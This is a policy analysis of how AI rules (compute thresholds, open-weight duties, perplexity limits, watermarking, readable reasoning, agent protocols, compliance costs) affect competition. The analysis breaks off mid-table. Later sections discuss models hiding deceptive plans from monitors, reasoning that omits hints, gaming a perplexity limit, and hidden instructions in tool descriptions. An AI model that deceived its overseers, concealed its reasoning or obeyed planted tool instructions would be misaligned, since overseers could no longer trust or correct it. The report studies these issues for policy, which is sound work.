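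Regulators accept such misses because a developer can work out the amount of computation before training begins. Testing a model's abilities would be a better measure of danger, but nobody can do that until the model exists. California's law directs the officials who review its definitions to prefer ones that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is an easy way to choose which models deserve expensive tests, and it works as long as dangerous models need a lot of computation.

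### How a capable model can stay below the line

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways a developer could build a highly capable model without crossing a compute threshold. Distillation is an obvious candidate. Suppose a "student" model with 30 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens generated by a "teacher" with 500 billion. Training the student takes only 1.8 × 10^24 operations, but generating the text takes another 10^25, at two operations per parameter for each token, for a total of about 1.2 × 10^25.

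European law closes much of this gap. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, counts synthetic data generation toward the total, so the student in the example would cross the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines also treat a smaller version of a general-purpose model as general-purpose if the original was. However, a company that distils a competitor's closed model usually doesn't know how large that model is, so it can't calculate the total. California's definition covers the original training run and later changes to an existing model but doesn't mention synthetic data.

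The formula can undercount reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and training favours those that score well. The developer may generate far more text than it trains on, and the formula misses the computation used to generate it. For example, ordinary training of the 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations. If the model then writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on 1 trillion of them, that adds 1.6 × 10^24 operations and takes it over the European threshold. SB 53, however, expressly includes reinforcement learning, and the European recital covers any method meant to improve a model before deployment.

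Computation at answer time is much harder to fit into a threshold based on training computation. The same model needs about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning in each of 100 attempts and picks the best, it needs about 10^18, or 10,000 times as much. It may solve much harder problems that way, yet none of this computation trains the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that the European threshold could miss the real source of such a model's abilities unless regulators stretched its wording on training computation "quite far".

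*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 if it used more computation when answering. The paper also says existing threshold rules do not address answer-time computation. That is true of the thresholds themselves, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does address it for models above the European threshold. Signatories must update their risk report if, for example, more answer-time computation materially changes what a model can do. The code therefore does not cover a model trained below the threshold, even if answer-time computation makes it as capable as a larger one.

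Regulators have mostly responded by planning to review their compute thresholds. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied alternatives to measuring cumulative computation. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House, would let a federal official raise its compute threshold but not lower it. The official would have to consider advances in efficiency, but if those advances made smaller training runs dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to cover those runs.

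### Who chose the numbers, and whom they burden

It isn't clear who first proposed either number. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper, gave 10^26 operations as an example threshold. Its authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, alongside academics and think-tank researchers. Three months later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its drafters knew that danger doesn't depend on computation alone. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

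California's SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26, and required that the training cost more than $100 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. SB 53 kept the threshold but replaced the cost condition with one based on the developer's revenue. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, and the Commission said at the time that this would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

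Employees of the leading labs therefore helped to develop the idea, and the same number appeared in the law within months. This is reasonable evidence that the labs influenced the law, although many people outside the companies also supported the idea. One author, Sara Hooker, worked at Cohere at the time and has since become a prominent critic of compute thresholds. According to one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, companies also lobbied to raise the European threshold, which they would have been unlikely to do if it protected them.

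The thresholds burden the leading labs more than most of their rivals, because developers below them are exempt from the strictest duties. But a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what a good data-centre chip achieved in 2024, takes about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour, the final training run would cost about $14 million, not including staff, data and failed experiments. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million.

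A compute threshold could most plausibly hurt a rival by giving a start-up the same duties as a much larger company. California mostly avoids this by requiring only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must publish basic information about each model and report serious incidents. The EU has no revenue test for systemic-risk models. Its code lets small companies write less detailed reports, but a start-up that spends $14 million on a training run must still assess the same risks as Google.

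Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes lowering the American threshold to 10^25 but covering only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A small company with a very efficient and dangerous model would be exempt. Anthropic acknowledges that governments may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities. The proposal would make no sense as a plan to keep out small competitors, although it would cover a large rival that publishes its weights.

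The emphasis on large training runs made sense in 2023, when the most capable models also took the most computation to train. It isn't a regulatory default, because developers don't have to justify training a model with less computation. If anything, the thresholds favour developers who find methods that need less. The main danger is that the rules will fail to cover a harmful model because its developer trained it differently from the leading labs.

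### What an open-weight developer can do about each duty

Developers of models above the threshold have the same formal duties whether they publish the weights or keep them private, but they can't perform all of those duties in the same way, as the table shows.

| Duty | Source | Can an open-weight developer comply? | Safety reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect weights from theft | EU code, SB 53 | Yes; the duty ends when it publishes the weights | A thief could remove the safeguards |
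| Make safeguards resist attack | EU code | Differently; they may have to survive retraining | Users may try to misuse the model |
| Monitor the model after release | EU code | Differently; through public reports and research instead of its own logs | Some dangers appear only in use |
| Report serious incidents | EU code, SB 53 | Yes, but it may learn of them later | Authorities can warn others and investigate |
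| Update the risk assessment | EU code | Partly; it can't see private modifications | New uses can create new risks |
| Withdraw or recall a dangerous model | EU code | Not fully; it can stop distribution but can't delete copies | Testing before release may miss a danger |

Drafters made even the duty to protect model weights compatible with open release. Under the EU code, the duty ends when the developer makes the weights available for download. SB 53 similarly covers "unreleased model weights", and the FRONTIER Act covers "nonpublic" ones. The EU code also exempts a closed model if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. A powerful open release can therefore reduce the security duties of closed developers whose models are less capable.

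Monitoring is harder for an open developer, but still possible. Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods, and most don't require control of the servers. An open developer can offer rewards for finding flaws, collect complaints, fund outside research, and search public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. It can't log requests on other people's machines, and it will miss anything that users keep to themselves. It does have an advantage in meeting the code's requirement to give independent evaluators access to its most capable models, because publishing the weights is an accepted way to do that. But the evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards, which the developer may not want to publish.

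The code's treatment of safeguards is fairly close to a performance standard. Its examples include both company A's request filter and company B's cleaned training data, from the earlier comparison of two imagined companies. A developer may choose other safeguards, as long as they are robust enough for the way it releases the model. The code says safeguards should withstand attacks such as retraining and "jailbreaking", which means wording requests cleverly to get around a refusal. Company B must take retraining more seriously than company A, because its users have the model's weights and can retrain it. This makes B's task harder, but the difficulty comes from publishing the weights rather than from the code.

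Withdrawal is the only duty that an open-weight developer clearly can't perform in full. A signatory that can no longer show that a model's risks are acceptable must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". Company B can remove the weights from its website, ask other sites to do the same and publish a safer version, but people can keep using old copies. SB 53 contains no duty to withdraw a model.

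This limitation has mattered more since August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can now restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. A developer of open-weight models could obey an order to stop distributing one, but it is uncertain whether the Commission would consider that enough with thousands of copies still in circulation. Anthropic's framework would likewise let an American agency, in extreme cases, require restrictions on models that developers have already released.

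Responsibility for modified models is another weak point. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model usually becomes its provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Retraining the model on 10 million tokens to make it accept dangerous requests would take roughly 500,000 times less, so under this test the person who removed the safeguards wouldn't become a provider or take on a provider's duties. The original developer would still have duties for the model it released.

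Closed models can change after release too. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that a model has clear boundaries at deployment and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. AI agents fit both assumptions poorly, because they use outside tools and adapt as they work. The developer of a closed model can monitor its own servers but may know little about what customers have connected the model to.

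### What the open-source exemptions cover

The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models deal with paperwork more than with safety. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, a developer that qualifies doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare documentation for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need a representative there. It must still follow copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

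To qualify for the exemption, the developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. A licence with commercial restrictions probably wouldn't qualify. Llama 3.1's licence, for example, required very large companies to ask Meta for permission. The developer also can't charge for the model. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes that the Commission interprets this broadly, so charging for technical support or maintenance can also count. Many open developers earn their money from such services and could therefore lose the exemption.

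These exemptions end when a model is classed as a systemic risk. A developer that releases the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must therefore meet every duty, including those that are hardest to meet without control of the weights. The law gives open developers the most relief where their models are probably least dangerous. This is reasonable safety policy, but it doesn't help them compete with the leading labs.

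Very small models may fall outside the general-purpose rules. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's example exceeds the draft threshold but not the final one. The change mainly helps small developers, whether or not they publish their weights.

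SB 53 has no open-source exemption. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, which covers publishing weights. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that may require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. An open developer can do this assessment before publishing, and a company that releases the weights of a closed model should have to check whether its old assessment still holds.

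### The dispute over recall

Both sides agree that nobody can recall published weights. In July 2026, Anthropic cited this as one reason open models may be riskier, along with the difficulty of adding safeguards to them and monitoring their use. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories include Meta, Mistral and Nvidia, concedes that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that closed models aren't safe by default, because attackers can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It adds that open models let many more people look for flaws and build defences.

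The letter's comparison with open-source software works better for some risks than for others. When someone finds a security flaw in a web browser, users install the fix because the flaw puts them at risk. An open model that gives its users bad medical advice can improve in the same way. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon has no reason to install a safer version, and publishing the flaw may even help that person choose which version to keep. For deliberate misuse, outside scrutiny can't fully replace the ability to switch off every copy.

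Outside scrutiny can still help the public defend itself, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic doubts that defenders will always gain more than attackers. It worries that a capable model could quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while vaccines and other defences take years. Neither side has shown that its argument holds for every kind of risk, so a single rule for all open models would probably be wrong.

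Anthropic says it wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Whether such a rule is neutral depends on the test. Suppose a model gives useful help with 2 of 100 dangerous requests when it is released, and with 60 after an afternoon of retraining. If testers may retrain a model only when its users could, the closed version passes and the open version fails. That result is fair if the closed weights stay secret, but if someone steals them, the closed version becomes just as dangerous as the open one, and nobody can recall either. A neutral rule therefore has to count the risk of theft against closed models, as the EU code does by requiring their developers to protect the weights.

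Established companies have commercial interests on both sides of this dispute. Willison counted 235 companies behind the open letter by August 2026, and some of the largest, including Nvidia and Amazon, earn money from the chips or servers on which open models run. Companies also change sides. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats openness as a commercial choice that depends on a developer's competitive position. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025 while keeping its best ones closed. Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without publishing the weights, so a rule favouring closed weights, which would have hurt the company in 2024, might help it now.

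The European duty to withdraw a dangerous model addresses a real risk, but it also favours closed developers. Recall is a normal remedy for products like toys and cars under the product-safety law on which the AI Act is modelled, so the duty can be explained without lobbying. The advantage is limited as long as an open developer can show before release that its model's risks are acceptable and will stay so. It would be much larger if a future harmonised standard required every developer to be able to recall its model, however low the risk.

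## Whether the rules favour particular safety techniques

Rules can favour particular safety techniques, as well as particular ways of releasing a model. Of four techniques that the leading companies developed or promoted, only the marking of AI-made content is already a legal duty, and the rules on it favour closed models. OpenAI has proposed limiting how well models may predict text, but no law sets such a limit. Researchers recommend that models reason in words people can read, and an EU code mentions this as one option. The US standards agency's plans refer to Anthropic's protocol for AI agents.

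### A capability limit based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable their systems may become relative to people. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had enough safeguards. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards.

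Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text it has not seen before, and lower is better. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5.

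Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before the training that teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. The table converts the scores from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column shows the same kind of average as the example.

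| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

Models have recently been moving through these seemingly small differences quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and about five months at the newer one. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, since OpenAI admits that it measured the scores on a small amount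 of text.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to not crossing a first limit until they reach some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Altman and Brockman didn't say in their post where that limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss is a poor basis for a limit.

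Loss misses much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A later model, o3, scores 149 with roughly the same loss, as Lorica noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

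Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game, because a lab can make its score look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. A milder version would be harder to spot. If a model had a log-perplexity of 0.70 and the minimum allowed were 0.75, its developer could raise the score to about 0.83 by making the model give a one-in-a-million chance to a punctuation mark that accounts for 1 per cent of tokens. The model would then appear to be well within the limit and would be almost as useful as before.

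His last objection is that labs would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, agrees, arguing that more reinforcement learning reliably makes it harder to keep a model's behaviour in line with what people want. A metric can therefore steer design before any law exists, because if the labs adopted the limit voluntarily, each would have a reason to move money and researchers into whatever the metric doesn't count.

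### Which designs a perplexity limit would favour

The way a model divides text into tokens could determine whether it breaks a limit. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total surprise of 130 units. One divides the passage into 130 tokens and scores 1.0 per token. The other uses 160 shorter tokens and scores 0.81. If the limit prohibits scores below 0.9, only the second model breaches it. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) warns that a naive comparison would therefore make Anthropic look much closer to any fixed limit.

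Statisticians can correct for differences in token counts. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* multiplies each model's score by its number of tokens to get the total surprise, then converts that to a common token count. In the example, both models would score 1.0. Larsen and colleagues add that a third party could fairly easily create one shared test text, which would also solve the problem that each lab now uses its own private code.

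Neither correction helps a developer whose model doesn't learn by predicting the next token. Some models learn to fill in gaps or to predict several tokens at once, and Larsen and colleagues find it unclear how the limit should apply to them. The developer of such a model would probably have to negotiate its own measure, while a developer of a next-token model could report a number it already tracks.

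It is hard to say which company a limit would help. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining, so OpenAI has shown that it can improve its models a great deal without lowering their loss. But its pretraining is now improving fast, and a limit would slow that. Labs further behind would gain time to catch up, which is the opposite of what an incumbent trying to exclude them would want.

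A perplexity limit resembles a performance standard because it doesn't prescribe a training method. However, it measures how well a model predicts text, not how dangerous it is, much as a rule about twisting force measures something that matters only for bottles with caps. A better performance standard would test for dangerous abilities, though such tests are noisier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures depend less on how a model learns, but outsiders would need access to the company to check them.

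Kaplan concedes that loss is a far better measure of capability than training computation, which several laws already use. Larsen and colleagues would also support a perplexity limit despite its faults, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They would prefer it to cover new training methods too, because a lab could otherwise keep improving its methods in private and leap ahead once the limit was lifted.

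The proposal could become law in several ways. Altman said that discussing perplexity could further the goals of the White House accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering whether to make those commitments binding. Pachocki himself argued in September that voluntary commitments should become mandatory standards, Mink reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

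California may move sooner. On 7 December 2026, Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill that could limit how fast, and even how far, AI capabilities advance. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that the government would decide how those limits change over time. Officials would then need to measure capability, and a metric would have an advantage if two leading labs had already published years of scores on it.

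### Marking AI-made content

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House they would develop ways for people to tell when sound or images came from AI. The EU's AI Act imposed a similar duty the following year. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. But the companies may have had little influence on this duty. China has also required hidden labels in AI-made files since September 2025, and governments have an obvious interest in identifying fakes.

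The Act doesn't name a product. The two best-known methods work quite differently. One of them, C2PA, is a standard from a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. It attaches a signed record to a file, showing which tool made it and how people edited it. The signature reveals tampering, but anyone can remove the record, and a screenshot doesn't include it.

Google DeepMind's SynthID puts a watermark in the content itself. For text, a secret key gives every possible next token a random-looking score, and the system slightly favours tokens with high scores. In a simplified version, each token scores 0 or 1. About half the tokens in ordinary text score 1, while in marked text it might be 60 per cent. A 200-token passage with 120 ones is suspicious, but about one ordinary passage in 350 would reach that number by chance. A 1,000-token passage with 600 ones is practically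 certain to carry the mark. The method works poorly on short answers and on facts with only one natural wording, and a thorough paraphrase can remove the mark.

The EU's code on marking and labelling is much more detailed than the Act. Its drafters concluded that no single technique was enough. In their March 2026 draft, they asked for two layers, secured metadata and a watermark, and made two other methods optional: logging a system's outputs, and fingerprinting, which means storing a compact description of each output to match against later. C2PA suits the metadata layer and SynthID the watermark layer. Google, which owns SynthID and helps to run C2PA, would therefore have had little to change.

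That is a real advantage for Google, but its competitors can copy much of what it does. The C2PA specification is free to use, and Google open-sourced the text version of SynthID in 2024. The code also has more than 180 signatories, so it isn't limited to the largest labs. A developer with a single very strong mark has more reason to complain, because it would have to explain why it doesn't need a second layer.

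### What marking means for open models

The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover Article 50, so providers of open image generators must also mark their output. A closed developer can add the mark on its own servers, where users can't interfere, whereas an open developer has to rely on users to leave the marking code in place. When Stable Diffusion, an open image model, came out in 2022, its sample program added a watermark that users could disable by removing one line of code.

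One answer is to build the mark into the model's weights. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Pierre Fernandez and colleagues adjusted the part of an image model that produces the final picture, so that every picture carried a mark without an extra step. Other researchers later removed the mark with further training. The first draft of the EU code, in December 2025, nevertheless called for developers of open-weight models to encode marks in the weights during training. Such a clause makes open developers depend on a less mature technique than their closed competitors use. Logging and fingerprinting can't replace it, because open developers never see most of their models' output.

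An open developer can argue that a tamper-proof mark isn't technically feasible, and the Act's wording partly supports this. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, is stricter. It covers generators of images, video and audio with more than a million monthly users. A company that licenses such a system must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the marking. An open developer can revoke the licence but can't take back the copy. From 2027, websites that offer model weights for download also must not knowingly offer a generative system that doesn't include the required marks.

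The rule on download sites comes closer to shutting models out of the market than anything in the European code, because a model that lacks one technique could lose its main means of distribution. It hasn't taken effect yet, so there is no evidence of how many models it will affect. A developer can also comply fairly easily by including a mark that works until somebody removes it.

The main alternative is to mark authentic content instead. Some cameras already sign their photographs with C2PA records. This places no burden on AI developers, but it does not cover the billions of unsigned photographs already in circulation. Software that tries to detect AI-written text without a mark has a poor record. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy, after it had caught only 26 per cent of AI-written text in tests.

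A performance standard could replace the two layers. It might require detectors to recognise 95 per cent of a system's output after ordinary compression and cropping, while wrongly flagging no more than one human-made item in 10,000. A developer could then use one strong mark or several weak ones. Open models would probably pass if the test covered only ordinary handling of a file, but would probably fail if testers could also alter the model. The drafters would therefore have to decide whether the rule is meant to catch careless users or determined forgers.

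### Reasoning that overseers can read

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A person or another AI system can read these steps and may notice a plan to cheat or deceive before the model acts on it. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommended that developers measure how easily they can monitor this reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model. They also warned that this means of monitoring could be lost, because new models could be designed to reason without writing out the steps.

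A model can instead pass its internal numerical state from one step to the next without turning it into words. Shibo Hao and colleagues tried this at Meta in 2024. Their model did better on some logic problems that needed planning than one that reasoned in text, but worse on school mathematics. If the method becomes cheaper or more capable, developers will have a commercial reason to adopt it, and if they do, overseers will lose written reasoning they can read.

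The AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require a model to reason in text. The EU's code for general-purpose models does not require it either, but lists transparency into written reasoning among the emerging safeguards a developer might use. The code also calls for developers to show this reasoning to outside evaluators if it is available. A developer whose model reasons without text can therefore sign the code.

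Any disadvantage would come from how officials judge the evidence. A signatory has to show that its model's risks are acceptable. If most developers support that case with readable reasoning, an assessor may well ask for extra evidence from the developer of a model that doesn't reason in text. That could be fair, because the developer has given up a safeguard and should have to show what replaces it.

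Readable reasoning is also weaker evidence than it appears. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39 per cent. A rule requiring written reasoning would therefore not guarantee an honest account of how a model reached its answer.

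Not all leading labs would gain from a rule requiring them to publish their models' reasoning. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from customers since 2024, partly to stop competitors from training on it, while DeepSeek, an open-weight competitor, shows R1's reasoning in full. The rule would therefore burden OpenAI more than DeepSeek. A duty to show the reasoning only to regulators would suit both companies.

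Pachocki's proposal would not preserve today's method either. He expects current ways of auditing models to work less well as the models improve, and his example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. One candidate is tools that interpret a model's internal activity. These could in principle work whether or not a model writes out its reasoning, though they are harder to use and their results are harder to check.

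A performance standard could measure whether oversight works, whatever technique the developer uses. Testers could hide 100 harmful actions among 10,000 ordinary ones and require the developer's overseers to catch at least 90, with no more than 50 false alarms. The same thresholds would apply whether or not the model reasoned in text. However, staged actions may be easier to catch than real ones, especially if the model can tell that it is being tested.

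### Protocols for AI agents

An AI agent needs a way to use other software, such as a calendar or a database. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common format for these connections. Ten AI applications and fifty tools could need 500 separate connectors without a common format, but only 60 with one, because each application and each tool needs only its own. OpenAI and Google announced support within about five months. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block, under the nonprofit Linux Foundation.

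MCP spread because developers found it useful, before any government took an interest. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, started an initiative on AI agents to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. That month NIST's cybersecurity centre published a paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they may do. The paper listed MCP among the standards the centre might use, alongside OAuth, a common way to give an app limited access to someone's account.

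A mention in a planning paper is not a requirement, and NIST can't order companies to follow its advice. But federal agencies can write a standard into their contracts, and Texas already gives companies a legal defence for following NIST's risk framework. If NIST later recommends MCP for identifying agents, government suppliers may find it hard to use anything else.

Compliance with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) would be a weak basis for judging safety, because MCP mainly solves a compatibility problem, and a company can follow it exactly and still run an unsafe agent. Its first version had no standard way to check who was making a request, and a revision added one in March 2025. The following month, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious tool's description could contain hidden instructions to the agent.

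Anthropic gains some influence and goodwill from MCP's success, and its engineers know the protocol well. However, competitors use MCP for free, and the protocol works with both open-weight and closed models, so it is a poor example of foreclosure. A rule based on MCP would be more of a problem for agents that operate a screen by clicking and typing. Suppose a rule required developers to log every MCP request. A screen-based agent makes no such requests, so its developer would have to seek an exception even if it recorded every click.

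Agents can also connect through ordinary programming interfaces, which existed long before MCP, or through the protocol for communication between agents that Google published in 2025. Anthropic has also changed how it recommends using MCP. In November 2025 its engineers described a task in which an agent wrote code to call its tools instead of loading every tool's description first, which cut the text the model had to process from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. A rule that had required the original method a year earlier would have kept that less efficient method in use.

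For safety, a performance standard would do better than naming a protocol. It could require that an agent stay within the permissions its user has granted, that the developer can trace each action to a responsible person or company, and that the user can cut off the agent's access within a minute. Testers could give an agent access to one folder, plant instructions telling it to open another, and check whether it does. But a performance standard can't ensure that two programs can exchange messages, because they need a shared format. A government that wants agents from several suppliers to work together therefore has a good reason to name a protocol, as long as it tests the agents' safety separately.

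## Whether compliance costs keep competitors out

A rule that favours one design shuts out others only if their developers can't afford to comply another way. Published estimates suggest that complying with AI safety rules costs far less than training a leading model, and the expensive duties don't apply to most small developers. There is little sign so far that compliance costs have driven any developer out of the market. But regulators have barely begun to enforce the rules, and Europe's privacy law helped the largest companies for a while after it took effect.

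### Estimates of the cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models. The nonprofit, which works on AI policy, estimated the cost of rules that the European Parliament had proposed and that were generally stricter than the final Act. It used public data, interviews with people at AI companies and testing organisations, and the cost of approving products such as cars and medical devices. It assumed that a developer would add five staff for three months to test a model trained with 10^24 operations, and that testing would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in computation.

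| Cost per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External tests | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

Computation rises a hundredfold across the table, but the cost of compliance rises by only about 70 per cent, so most of that cost is fixed.

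The Future Society published these figures during the final negotiations on the Act, to argue for stricter rules. It left out the cost of protecting a model's weights from theft, which the EU code later required. Its percentages also look small partly because it compared compliance costs with the price of buying chips, which a developer can reuse for the next model. Renting chips for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $14 million at 2024 prices, and compliance would add 7 or 8 per cent to that. If the developer also spends €41 million on staff, as The Future Society assumed, compliance would add less than 2 per cent to the total.

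Estimated compliance costs for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, are often proportionally higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 per system and up to 17 per cent of development costs. The 17 per cent comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission. The study's researchers later explained that it applied only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's statistical office put the cost of compliance for a high-risk system at roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year after that.

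The European Commission has little evidence of its own. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports a survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early, which got 44 responses. Officials concluded that costs would rise by an average of 34 per cent if harmonised standards weren't ready. But 40 per cent of those who answered that question gave no figure, and the average is 34 per cent only if they are all counted as expecting no increase. Without them it is about 57 per cent. Judging by the percentages, as few as 15 companies may have answered the question.

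For the American state laws, the nearest official estimate of compliance work is for a federal reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, which Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculated to be about 333 hours each. Three industry groups called the total far too low. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, then asked several language models to read New York's RAISE bill, which legislators later weakened, and estimate the work involved. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 for each later year.

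A language model's guess is poor evidence of what a company will spend, and Rinehart called his earlier estimates of this kind "heroic". But even 2,810 hours at $100 an hour comes to only $281,000, and SB 53 doesn't require the yearly audits that were in the RAISE bill.

### The burden on a large and a small developer

Suppose a very large developer earns €40 billion a year and releases ten models trained with 10^26 operations each, while a small developer earns €20 million a year and releases one model trained with 10^25 operations. The next table uses The Future Society's figures, but counts the €330,000 quality management system once per company rather than per model.

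| | Very large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | €40 billion | €20 million |
| Quality management system | €0.33 million | €0.33 million |
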